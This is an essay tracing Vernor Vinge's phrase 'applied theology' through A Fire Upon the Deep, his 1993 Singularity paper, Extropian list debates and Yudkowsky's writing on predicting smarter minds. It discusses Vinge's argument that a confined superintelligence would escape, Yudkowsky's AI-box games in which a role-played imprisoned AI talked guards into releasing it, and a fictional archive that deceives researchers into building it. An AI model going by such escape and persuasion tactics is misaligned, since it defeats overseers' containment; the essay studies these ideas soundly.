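# "Applied theology": Vernor Vinge's phrase for reasoning about superintelligent Powers

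## The phrase in A Fire Upon the Deep and the idea behind it

In Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), "applied theology" is the discipline of reasoning about the Powers. A Power is a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Ordinary people in the novel deal with Powers much as believers have dealt with gods, asking for help and trying to work out what the Powers want from them. Outside the novel, people have come to use the phrase for speculation about what superintelligences would want and do. Seminaries use the same phrase for the study that prepares clergy for preaching and pastoral care.

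Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, believed that superintelligent minds were coming. The novel grew out of the trouble this belief caused him as a writer.

### The wall in front of the novelist

A novelist can invent a faster ship without knowing how to build one, but inventing a mind much cleverer than his own is harder, because he has to supply its plans, and any plan he can think of is one that a human could think of. A forecaster can't work out such a mind's plans for the same reason, and if such minds end up running the world, neither of them can describe that world.

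Vinge introduced the idea to general readers in 1983, in a short piece for the magazine *Omni*. He borrowed the physicists' word "singularity" for the point past which humans can no longer make sense of the future. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), he avoided having to depict the event by leaving it out. The characters jump forward in time inside stasis fields and emerge on an empty Earth. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, an evolving humanity has left it behind. The characters can argue about where everyone went, but no one who left is there to tell them. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017), an appreciation of Vinge on the site Tor.com, treats that vanished future as impossible to describe and his next novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, as his solution to that problem.

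The full argument came a year after *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. "The Coming Technological Singularity" has circulated under several titles since. In the abstract, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gave humanity thirty years to acquire the means of creating superhuman intelligence, and expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. The reasoning, as Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, laid it out, goes like this:

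1. Greater-than-human intelligence could arrive by four routes: a computer that wakes up, a network that wakes up together with its users, a person joined very closely to a machine, or a biologically improved brain. The first three depend on hardware, and hardware had been improving steadily for decades. Vinge would be surprised to see the event before 2005 or after 2030.
2. Once such minds drive progress, progress speeds up, and some of what they make will be cleverer minds still, at shorter intervals. Natural selection tries out designs by letting animals live and die. Humans run the trial in their heads, thousands of times faster, and the new minds would outpace us in the same way.
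3. At that point the old models of the future fail. This is the Singularity in Vinge's sense, and it requires superhuman minds. Fast technology alone would only bury people in riches that they never properly absorbed.
4. If it can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings a military, economic or artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first.
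5. Nobody can safely lock the result up.

Vinge argued most inventively for the last step. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results from outside. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a minute for them is almost two years for the prisoner. Over years of subjective time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. He thought building rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.

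The prisoner in that house is only a human mind running fast, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. Vinge compared the difference to that between dogs and humans, since a dog with a sped-up mind could live a thousand years and might still never reach a single human insight. Readers can judge the locked-house case by imagining their own wish to get out, but they have no similar experience to draw on for a strongly superhuman mind. When Vinge asked what would happen a month or two after such a mind arrived, he admitted, "I have only analogies to point to". The essay's claim that humans could not understand such minds is therefore a conjecture supported by analogies like the dog, and Vinge restated it more carefully in 1998.

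Vinge also allowed that superintelligence might never emerge. At a workshop in August 1992, some participants estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, hardware performance might level off long before machines could become superintelligent.

Vinge wrote that hard science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", but in the same essay he guessed at what lay beyond it. Humans might go extinct, or minds of roughly human ability might survive as components of larger ones, some of them doing only signal processing. He also argued that any mind hoping to live indefinitely must keep growing, or after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop, and that once it had grown enough it might feel little kinship with the person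 it had been. He believed that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, which is a fair description of applied theology.

### The Zones and the Powers

*A Fire Upon the Deep* divides the galaxy into four Zones of Thought, regions whose physics limits how intelligent a mind or machine can be. Vinge had first used the idea in the novella "The Blabber" (1988). The Unthinking Depths surround the galactic core, and hardly any thought is possible there. Next comes the Slow Zone, which contains Earth. Human brains work there, but self-aware machines and faster-than-light travel are impossible. Both are possible in the Beyond, the next zone out. The outermost zone, the Transcend, is the only place where superintelligence can exist and is the home of the Powers.

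The fan encyclopedia TV Tropes describes this as the Singularity turned sideways, making it a boundary in space rather than time. This lets a storyteller have people live for thousands of years on the near side, watch their neighbours cross, send messages over and sometimes get a reply, whereas a Singularity in time leaves everyone either ignorant before it or incomprehensible after it. The critic John Clute, introducing a reissue of the novel, traced the device to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region of space that had been dulling every brain in it. Clute (2020) thought Vinge was the only space-opera writer of his generation to build a galaxy truly fit for telling stories in. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the device to Vinge's view that writing directly about superintelligence was either boring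 or impossible.

Civilisations high in the Beyond often transcend to become Powers, and then they drop out of the affairs of everyone beneath them. Clute calls Powers "gods—or creatures we easily confuse with gods", and the qualification matters because nothing about them is supernatural. They can die or run short of communications bandwidth, and both happen in the plot. The Strange Horizons reviewer describes their concerns as mostly incomprehensible to lesser minds. A Power that turns back towards the rest of the galaxy with malign intent is called a Perversion.

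Vinge hardly ever writes from a Power's point of view. He opens the book by admitting that "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails", and after the prologue he shows the Powers through what they do to other people. The characters also have only those actions to work with. A reader of *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* (2026) objected that the superintelligences he remembered were not much like language models, and the essay's author agreed that the Powers stay inscrutable apart from the bits of action we see.

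### What the discipline knows

The reader learns most of the theology through Ravna Bergsndot, a librarian and the only human employee at Relay, a communications hub in the Beyond. Pham Nuwen is a man revived from an ancient wreck, and a Power called Old One has used him as its mouthpiece. By chapter 22, Old One is dead, Relay is in ruins, and Pham is just coming out of a long catatonia aboard the ship that carried him and Ravna away.

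He tells Ravna that Old One frantically forced information into his mind in its last moments. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *A Fire Upon the Deep*, she recognises this as "godshatter", a phenomenon from Applied Theology in which a dying Power downloads its knowledge into a lesser being. The two are lovers talking in private, and she uses the term to diagnose what has happened to him. Earlier in the chapter she has tried to comfort him with a precedent, the story of Gods' Doom, when a surge in the Zone boundary killed some Powers and reduced others to minds of human level.

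Applied theology has recorded cases and a vocabulary for sorting them. Ravna can therefore name what happened to Pham, but she can't tell from the name what Old One put in his head or what it is for. She learns some of this only because Pham can report it. The discipline is probably most like seismology before anyone understood plate tectonics, when researchers had decent records of where and how often earthquakes happened but knew very little about why.

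People on the Known Net, the galaxy's message network, reason in the same way whether or not they use the name. matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, a commentary that quotes the novel at length, collects their lore on "Class Two" perversions. One appears about once a century and lasts about ten years. It is openly malevolent and grows symbiotic structures in the High Beyond. Their origins vary widely, from leftover weapons to badly made jokes by Powers no longer around. Powers in general may be hostile, playful or indifferent, but nearly all have better uses for their time than exterminating the small creatures below. This lore gives base rates and a rough typology, but the plot then introduces a case that does not fit them.

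### The High Lab and the wrong diagnosis

Researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation in the Beyond, find a five-billion-year-old archive in the Low Transcend and build a station, the High Lab, to open it. They have reasonable grounds to infer that it is safe, since the archive is not alive, it runs no automation, and they have brought clean machines of their own. They also believe, as *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* notes, that they could isolate whatever they started and shut it off if it proved dangerous. But to reach the deeper layers, they have to follow the archive's own recipes, both for what they build and for modifying the network it runs on. When that network wakes as a Power, it turns out that their only evidence of the archive's good intentions had come from the archive itself.

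Blueshell, a trader and one of the plant-like Skroderiders, explains the trap in chapter 8, in a passage that SuperSummary quotes. He says there are countless recipes for exploiting the Transcend safely, but they can be examined properly only in the Transcend, and when they run on the devices they describe, "the recipes themselves become sentient". Checking whether a recipe is safe can therefore mean running the very thing being checked. This is a worse problem for applied theology than ignorance, because its students cannot always study their subject from outside it.

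Some of the staff suspect that a Perversion is being born, load the children into coldsleep and flee with the Countermeasure, which may work against it. The new Power, soon to be called the Blight, misjudges them despite being vastly more intelligent. In the prologue, as SuperSummary recounts it, the Power goes after the armed frigate that carries archive data and lets a cargo vessel go as unimportant, although the Countermeasure is aboard.

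Observers elsewhere diagnose a Class Two perversion from rumours, a few fly-through reports and the historical record. One posting on the Net forecasts some thirteen years of danger for nearby civilisations. In chapter 15 Pham, speaking from Old One's point of view, also treats the danger as temporary, dismissing the Blight as a nuisance that will destroy itself. By chapter 16 its expansion has slowed to the predicted limits. Then the Blight kills Old One and wrecks Relay in an attack it had long prepared. As it dies, Old One says that the Blight was never a Class Two perversion and that it can only guess at the truth: "Something very old, very big."

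matt.sh blames the characters for assuming human-level motives and for matching the Blight to strategies already on file. The second charge sticks. The first is harder to sustain, since nothing in a ten-year lifespan depends on human motives, and Old One, which made the same error, was not human. The trouble was the evidence that seemed to confirm the diagnosis. A short-lived perversion would slow down after a while, and so would a patient one that was getting ready to strike, so the slowdown should have moved nobody's opinion very far.

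Others on the Net draw worse conclusions from the same material. The Alliance for the Defense promotes the theory that the Blight spreads through humanity, and calls for war on human worlds. According to matt.sh, only one regular poster, a cloud-like alien, is right about everything. Its messages are easy to mistake for more noise on a first reading.

### Old One and Pham Nuwen

Old One comes to the Beyond asking about the Straumli disaster and offers a great deal in exchange for a living human to study. The Vrinimi Organization, which runs Relay, first approaches Ravna, who angrily refuses, and then offers Pham. Based on its own records, it believes it revived him from a wreck in the Slow Zone. In chapter 9 Ravna's employer Grondr tells her that Old One had altered those records and tampered with the physical remains. He concludes that Pham is an "Emissary Device", a construct with invented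 memories that Old One can operate whenever it has enough bandwidth. Ravna decides that people like her are "little fish in the abyss", safe from the fishers above but not from their lures.

Grondr is right about the control. The book's best inference about a Power may be Ravna's at the beach party in chapter 16. As SuperSummary tells it, she looks at her dataset, sees that Old One has seized more bandwidth than ever before, and correctly realises within moments that it is operating Pham again. Old One's traffic had earlier peaked at nearly 5 per cent of Relay's capacity, and it later passed 60 per cent. Ravna doesn't need a theory of what Old One wants, because a mind in the Transcend has to use a communication channel to control a body at Relay, and the operators can measure the traffic on that channel.

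Grondr is wrong about the memories, and so is Ravna, who confronts Pham with Grondr's conclusion in chapter 15. Pham half believes it himself for most of the voyage. In chapter 41, as he dies, he learns that his life as a prince and a trader really happened. He learns this through a mind that Old One assembled, so a reader might suspect another trick, but the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), shows Pham alive thousands of years earlier. Grondr had good evidence that Old One could forge a personal history and had forged some of Pham's, and he concluded from this that it had forged all of it.

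Old One's motives are less clear. Ravna thinks it is indifferent when it declines to help the refugees, and based on chapter 15 she is right. In the next chapter it summons a ship for her and fills Pham with godshatter, but by then the Blight is killing it. Either revenge or a belated concern for lesser beings would explain this help, and the characters have no way to tell which it was.

### The Countermeasure

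The rescuers set out with a rumour, heard by the Skroderiders, that some High Lab staff meant to escape with the recipe for a countermeasure. Ravna correctly infers that the refugee ship carries a weapon against the Blight. In chapter 25 Pham goes further and guesses, also correctly, that the weapon is the odd rot on the walls of the ship, which the parents of Jefri, one of the surviving children, had kept him away from. Pham expects it to strike when the Blight is searching most desperately. His evidence is partly Jefri's report and partly the godshatter, which amounts to revelation because he finds himself knowing things and cannot show anyone how he knows them.

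Revelation can also create distrust within a crew. In chapter 29 the godshatter leads Pham to conclude that someone built the Skroderiders billions of years ago as sleeper agents for the Blight. He is right about the species, but he goes on to distrust Blueshell, who is loyal. In chapter 39 Blueshell goes into danger anyway to prove that he is no Power's thrall, and asks Pham, "Can you prove as much?" Pham can't, because a dead Power's instructions are still unfolding in his mind.

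When Ravna sees the Countermeasure at work in chapter 41, she recognizes it from her reading as a machine made in the Transcend for use at the Bottom of the Beyond. Such a device has no mind of its own and works within the local limits as effectively as its builder could make it. Her identification is a textbook case of applied theology, and it proves correct. But she can't tell from her reading who built the machine, and she wonders whether it was the Blight or an enemy of the Blight.

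The machine moves the Zones. It draws the higher regions down to the planet for a few minutes, and then the boundary rebounds as a wave of Slowness that engulfs the Blight and a vast stretch of inhabited space, killing trillions. Pham, steering it, cannot predict whether the wave will reach a thousand light-years or ten thousand. He believes that something beyond the Powers designed the machine, and that even Old One had only guessed. He says he may be signalling to its makers, or what he has done may be like an insect bite that sets off a far larger reaction.

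*LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* reads the ending as a rescue by superintelligences that care about the lives of people in the Beyond. Pham's words don't support that much. An insect that bites a sleeper and gets slapped learns nothing about whether the sleeper is kind. The crew correctly inferred that the device existed, where it was, and that it could kill the Blight, but they had only a guess about the minds behind it, from the dying Pham, who offered two versions.

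## The Extropians argue about the Powers, 1996 to 1998

The Extropians were a transhumanist movement of the 1990s that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and many of them read Vinge closely. They had no Powers to observe, unlike the characters in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, who share a galaxy with Powers and have records of how earlier ones behaved. But many Extropians expected somebody to build a Power within a few decades, and some hoped to become one, so they argued on their email list about what a Power would want and whether a human could know.

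### The novel's words on the list

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish member of the list, kept a dictionary of transhumanist words on his Transhuman Page, where the latest dated entries under P are from 1997. He defined a Power as "a posthuman entity of tremendous intelligence and capability, possibly the result of transcending", and credited the novel. His definition makes a Power something that comes after humans, a slight change from the novel, where a Power can start out as almost anything, including a computer network built from an ancient recipe. He also credited Vinge with the term "perversion attack", meaning a break-in that turns somebody's computers against their owner.

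In Orion's Arm, a fictional universe that volunteers have been building together on the web since 2000, the gods are archailects, AIs that may spread across interstellar distances. Its glossary defines "archailectology" as the branch of theology that studies them. The volunteers took the word "blight" from Vinge and credited him. They also kept "Power", but in their entry for the word, Powers rank below the archailects and sometimes act as go-betweens for lesser minds. Parts of that entry repeat phrases from the entries for "Power" and "posthuman" in the dictionary by Sandberg, who helped to found the project.

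By 1996 people on the list were using "the Powers" and "the Beyond" without explanation. Damien Sullivan was posting as "Twirlip of Greymist", after Twirlip of the Mists, the alien on the novel's Known Net who turns out to be right. In September 1998 he used the Zones to explain economics. The High Beyond sells goods that the lower regions can't make even when they understand them, because its physics allows more complex forms of organisation. He argued that rich Western countries do the same, because literacy and reliable contracts let strangers work together in very large companies.

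The novel's name for the discipline caught on less. The only use of "applied theology" found so far in the list's archive is from 4 March 1999, though an archive that size may contain others. A subscriber called Delvieron had repeated a worry that calling posthumans gods brought in too many unwanted associations, and had listed fifteen jobs that people have given their gods, from creator to companion, so that the list could discuss each separately. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: PHIL:Extropianism and Theology*, asked from "an applied theology point of view" what kinds of gods people could "build or become". Creators seemed feasible, since people might terraform planets or make virtual worlds. A saviour was harder, because rescuing people from an ordinary threat is only heroism. He couldn't make sense of the redeemer, since nobody can pass guilt around like an object. Sandberg didn't mention Vinge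 in the post, and he was asking which Powers to make, whereas Ravna studies ones that already exist.

### Would a Power be good?

The longest argument about a Power's motives began in December 1996, in a thread called "Singularity-worship". Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, had told the list that after the Singularity it would cost effectively nothing to revive frozen bodies. One critic answered that there was no heaven and would be no Singularity. Another complaint was that the idea led to cultishness and passivity.

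Yudkowsky (1996) replied on 2 December, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, that he was the opposite of passive, since he wanted people to create smarter minds as soon as possible. He thought those minds could deal with whatever came afterwards, and he saw no point in discussing a world that contained them. Years after reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book on minds and formal systems, he was still finding things in it that he had missed. If a somewhat smarter human was that hard to follow, he argued, a Power would be far harder.

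Yet he was quite sure that the Powers would be ethical ("Of course"). He planned to hand the future to them as fast as possible, so he needed to know at least this much about them.

A day later, Yudkowsky (1996) gave his reasoning in a post under the same title. His example was someone who crosses a room to fetch a tissue for an itching nose. If there is already a tissue within reach, the walk has no point. A capable mind therefore needs the habit of asking what its goals are for, he argued. In humans this questioning ends at aims that evolution or upbringing put there, which have no justification of their own. A Power would question even those aims and arrive at the idea of a goal that justifies itself, which Yudkowsky called the Meaning of Life and likened to a First Cause. The justification wouldn't depend on any particular mind, so the goal would hold for all minds. A Power able to override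 its built-in goals would adopt it and so be ethical. A Power that hadn't yet found the Meaning would work on finding it, as Yudkowsky said he was doing. For the same reason, he warned against building in anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics.

Sullivan had already asked whose life the meaning was supposed to be the meaning of. Writing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) in *Re: Singularity-worship*, he said that to him the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. After reading the full argument, he questioned its last step in a reply of 9 December (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996), asking how Yudkowsky could assume that a Power which found the Meaning would be ethical when Yudkowsky didn't know what the Meaning was. Sullivan answered only "I care" to Yudkowsky's statement that he did not mind, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms if human lives had no objective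 meaning.

The argument also has an earlier gap. A mind can conceive of a self-justifying goal even if none exists, just as a student can conceive of a largest prime number. If no such goal exists, a Power that questions everything will either stop at some goal it happens to have or end up with none. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related point in 1998. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. It would not abandon this goal for a worthier one once it became clever enough, because rebelling against one's purpose in that way is at most a habit of human psychology.

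In an essay of the same year, Yudkowsky still called the Singularity good, but allowed that morality might be an arbitrary product of evolution, in which case he could be "suicidally wrong". He later dropped the argument and came to believe that intelligence helps an agent reach whatever goals it has but doesn't give it good ones, so a superintelligence would care about people only if its builders had managed to make it care.

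On 28 December Hara Ra (1996) quoted a version of Yudkowsky's argument and remarked that with "God" in place of "Powers" the thread "becomes theology". The likeness is real, since believers have also reasoned from God's perfect knowledge to God's goodness. But the substitution doesn't show whether Yudkowsky or Sullivan was reasoning badly, because it also turns Sullivan's question about the Meaning into a familiar sceptic's objection.

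### BlooP, FlooP and GlooP

Sullivan's separate argument about whether humans could understand a Power at all is probably the best thing in the thread. He took it from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, for which Hofstadter had invented some programming languages.

In BlooP, a programmer must set a limit on every loop before it starts. That is enough to test whether a given number is prime, since there are only so many divisors to try. In FlooP, a loop can keep running until a condition is met, even if that never happens. This makes FlooP universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any procedure that any computer can. FlooP can compute some well-defined functions that BlooP can't, however fast the machine. GlooP would be a language that could do more than FlooP, as FlooP can do more than BlooP, but as far as anyone knows, it can't exist.

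Sullivan applied this to people. Yudkowsky had described himself as an incomplete human in awe of Hofstadter. On Sullivan's model, Yudkowsky was at the level of BlooP. He correctly sensed that there was a higher level, FlooP, and then extrapolated to a GlooP above it, but there might be no level above FlooP. If at least some human minds are already universal, a Power would be vastly better at inventing things but could not comprehend anything they couldn't, a distinction Sullivan credited to Yudkowsky. Humans could never have produced the Power's results in any practical time, but they could follow them afterwards, at least in theory.

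Yudkowsky answered with an idea he called the Perceptual Transcend. With a great deal of computing power, a mind might take in all human knowledge at once, the way people take in a picture, and then build more complicated thoughts from it. He thought human brains could only simulate this "through billions of years of labor", so it made no practical difference that both kinds of mind were universal computers.

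Sullivan thought Yudkowsky had conceded the argument by granting that humans, given enough time, could work through a Power's thought. Vinge had used a sped-up dog in his 1993 essay to suggest how far other minds might exceed ours. Sullivan agreed that a dog would not have a human thought even if its mind ran for a billion years, but he thought humans had already crossed the only gap of that kind.

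To test the principle, suppose a Power hands over a proof of a trillion steps, each of which takes one second to check. One reader working without sleep would need about 31,700 years. A million readers checking a million steps each would finish in under twelve days, and everyone could then be confident that the theorem was true. But each reader would have seen only a millionth of the proof, and possibly nobody could explain why it worked. Sullivan himself conceded in 1998 that there could be "ideas we don't have the memory to hold the parts of", and compared this to the difference between a computer with four kilobytes of memory and one with sixteen megabytes.

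So universality would let people check a Power's mathematics if the Power wrote out its working. It is much less help in predicting what the Power is planning, which is what worries the characters in the novel, because nobody has the reasoning behind those plans.

### Hanson's discussion of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments on Vinge's Singularity from a dozen or so writers and scientists, including himself, and a reply from Vinge. A discussion on the Extropians list followed in September. Vinge noticed that this group mostly doubted his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas people in his earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

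They complained partly that the claim shut down discussion. Sandberg had lamented that many discussions ended with the statement that nothing about the world after the Singularity could be predicted, which stopped inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does for believers. Hanson agreed, saying that "unknowable" had become a mental block for a great many smart people, that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to think past it, and that he would like Vinge to rebuke the fans. Bostrom pointed out that, if the claim were taken literally, nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect that world, so there would be no reason to try to make the Singularity go well.

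That makes the claim inconvenient but not false. Hanson argued against it directly by criticizing Vinge's comparison, in which posthumans would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. He objected that this ranks all minds on a single scale and assumes that a creature can understand only what is at most slightly above its own level. Goldfish don't understand people, he argued, because they seem incapable of abstract understanding. Humans can think abstractly, and their sciences of mind already describe a wide variety of possible minds. If the best account of some new mind required concepts that nobody has yet, Hanson saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop them or have them explained. He also didn't accept that the limits of one brain were the limits of humanity, since groups already manage systems too complex for any member to grasp. He expected the future to become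 gradually harder to foresee, as it always had, with no point beyond which nothing could be foreseen.

This resembles Sullivan's argument, with language and abstraction in place of the universal computer, and it has a similar weakness. Someone can understand in general how a chess program works and still be unable to predict its next move. Later writers called this Vingean uncertainty.

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, more or less accepted the ladder of minds but argued that lower minds could still know something about higher ones. People on the list often said that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects. Finney replied that insects probably don't understand anything, including human society, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world. A butterfly flees from large animals, and the model is right about people, since some do try to catch butterflies.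 Lice and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time with models no better than that. By analogy, humans might draw a few correct conclusions about posthumans, at a level of detail that suits human minds, and miss nearly everything else.

Finney's butterfly has instincts about nets, but none that warn it when somebody is about to plough up the meadow, which will do far more harm to butterflies. Its instincts are also good only because, over millions of generations, the insects with worse ones died. Humans would have no such history when they met their first Power, and might not get a second try. Still, Finney claimed only that some aspects of posthuman behaviour would be predictable, and the butterfly example does support that.

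Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would send out a wave of colonisation in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences were competing, he expected economics to describe part of what they did. He also thought that the values of whoever built the first one might determine the rest of its behaviour, because a mind with that much technology would rearrange the world to suit its values and would not want to change them. A forecaster could then study the likely builders instead of trying to reproduce the superintelligence's thinking. Someone who made this forecast correctly might still have no idea what living in the resulting world would feel like, and Bostrom was happy to call posthumans incomprehensible in that sense.

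The physicist Michael Nielsen looked for things that even a dominant AI could not do. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. So people can find new limits on a superior mind by working out the consequences of physics they already have, without knowing what the mind is like. Nielsen was less hopeful about forecasting its politics or economy, because people forecast their own so badly.

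### Vinge's reply

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's central contention, which he restated as the claim that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in some general way, though perhaps slowly. His intuition was still against it, and he still supported the strong version of his own claim, that superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding. He was prepared to defend a milder version, which he called "still very credible". It held that, at the very least, progress and technology in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from anything in the past, and less knowable.

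Hanson had little reason to dispute the mild form of the claim, since he had already accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to foresee. They still disagreed about how much harder, and neither had a way to measure it.

Vinge also described a superhuman that would fit Hanson's view, and said this picture had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. It would be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Beneath its awareness, a huge society of simpler agents, like those in Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, would sift and combine vast amounts of information. The top level, which made the decisions, might be hardly deeper than a human. Such a mind might explain its choices only about as well as people explain their hunches, but it would at least be recognisable. Sullivan, reading the reply, thought companies already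 worked in much this way, with an ordinary human chief executive making decisions based on more processing than any human could do.

Elsewhere in the reply, Vinge suggested that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence at all, and might take it for "just another force of nature". His example was the Zones in his own novel. This would be worse for applied theology than an inscrutable Power.

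When asked to rebuke his fans, Vinge answered that he liked speculating about superhumans himself. He said it was fun, and that in a soft takeoff, a gradual transition to superhuman minds, it would be "a matter of life and death". He had invented the Zones partly as a place to play with the possibilities. On the list, in mid-September, he reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that it would bring forms of progress less understandable than those of the past. He left everything else open. Hanson, who had hoped to pin down and test a definite theory, wrote "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhumans.

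In the same post Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. He had therefore called speculation vital for a gradual takeoff, which he hoped for but did not expect. In a gradual takeoff, people could use their guesses about the new minds and correct them as they watched the minds develop. But Bostrom's argument gives speculation a purpose in a fast takeoff too. If the builders settle a superintelligence's values before it starts running, and it can then impose them within days, they have to work out whatever they can about such minds beforehand.

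## What SL4 and rationalist writers thought could be predicted, 2000 to 2026

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the mailing list SL4, and much of the Extropians' argument about superintelligence moved there. The name stands for "shock level four", his label for the most extreme future technologies. From 2006 he also wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and in 2009 his posts became the core of a new site, LessWrong.

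These writers don't seem to have adopted the novel's term "applied theology". Web searches found no use of it on SL4, Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, in Vinge's sense or any other. But the searches returned nothing at all from SL4's archive, so somebody may well have used the phrase there. The list's own name did reach LessWrong, where Bostrom, commenting as nick bostrom2, guessed that analogies work poorly in this area, but thought that deduction from first principles "at SL4, or SL15, or whatever" might be just as error-prone, or worse. His warning applies to most of what these writers concluded, since they had no superintelligence to check their deductions against.

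### Yudkowsky changes his mind about the wall

At first Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge that prediction fails at the Singularity, and in a mailing-list post of July 2001 he made "the breakdown of our predictions" part of what the word meant. In January 2002 he still held that no aspect of the Singularity was "knowably understandable", though his essay *Singularity Fun Theory* argued that a mind could live for a million years without getting bored. The mind would need an emotional stake in solving new problems, and he expected the supply of interesting problems to grow faster than its ability to exhaust them. He wanted only to show that at least one solution existed that humans could understand, not to predict that transhumans would live this way.

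That is a lower bound, one of the safer kinds of claim to make about a superior mind. If a human can think of one way to avoid boredom, a smarter mind that wants to avoid it should be able to do at least as well.

In the same year Yudkowsky tested a version of Vinge's locked house. He played an imprisoned AI and a volunteer played the guard in a private chat lasting at least two hours. He would pay the guard $10 in the first game, and $20 in the second, for not releasing him. Both guards, Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, let him out, and he refused to tell anyone how he had persuaded them. At the time he played only people who said they couldn't imagine even a superhuman AI persuading them. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and he later reported winning one and losing two of three more games for higher stakes. The prisoner was human every time,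 so the games can't measure what a superhuman prisoner could do, but they suggest that a guard's failure to think of a winning argument is poor evidence that there isn't one.

In September 2007, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, Yudkowsky divided views of the Singularity into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Intelligence Explosion and the Event Horizon. He attributed the last, which holds that we can't predict what happens after superintelligence, to Vinge. LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* gives the usual argument for it, that anyone who could always predict a superintelligence would have to be one. The entry accepts this but notes that it doesn't rule out every prediction.

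### Kasparov's next move

In two posts of October 2008, Yudkowsky used chess to work out what a weaker player can predict about a stronger one. He played perhaps two games a year and couldn't always predict where Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would move. If he could, he would be able to play as well as Kasparov by making the same moves. But he could rule out a few blunders, such as a move that let him checkmate Kasparov on the next turn, and he could be almost certain that Kasparov would win.

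Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, compared Kasparov with "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. In any given position, Yudkowsky would guess the same move for either man, because he could only look for the best move he could see himself. His belief that Kasparov was the better player therefore affected only his forecast of the result, where he put more probability on the huge class of final positions in which Kasparov had won.

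Chess players have a formula for this sort of forecast, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players get 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851, and a player must reach 2500 to become a grandmaster. The gap of 351 points gives about 0.88, which could mean 76 wins and 24 draws in a hundred games. Anyone who can divide can make this forecast, including people who don't know how a knight moves.

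Forecasting the moves is far harder. If a strong amateur had a 50% chance of guessing each of Kasparov's moves, the chance of guessing forty in a row would be about one in a trillion.

Yudkowsky's everyday example was a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't say whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but he confidently expects to arrive. To predict this, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city, but he doesn't need to know where the trip starts.

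One reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, yet nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another replied that the two predictions need different information. You can work out that the ball will reach the bottom from the odds of it going left or right at each bumper alone. To predict that Kasparov will win, you need to know not just the odds on each move but also that he is trying to win.

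Yudkowsky had made the same point with an imaginary chess opponent, a computer that picks each move at random according to the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves in that position. In any position, his forecast of the computer's next move would be the same as his forecast of Kasparov's, but he would beat the computer easily and lose to Kasparov.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with a player that chooses moves at random. Deep Blue makes a move only if it has rated that move above every alternative. If it makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found an advantage you missed, so you should expect to lose sooner. If the random player makes the same move, the move is probably bad, and your prospects improve. With unlimited computing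 power, you could follow every line of play to the end and wouldn't need a separate belief about your opponent's skill. Without it, knowing that your opponent is good gives you information about the result that your move-by-move probabilities leave out.

The name of this state of mind comes from an anecdote Vinge told about himself. He proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence to the editor John Campbell, who answered, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital agrees with Campbell that people can't predict a smarter mind's exact actions, but rejects the conclusion that they can know nothing about it.

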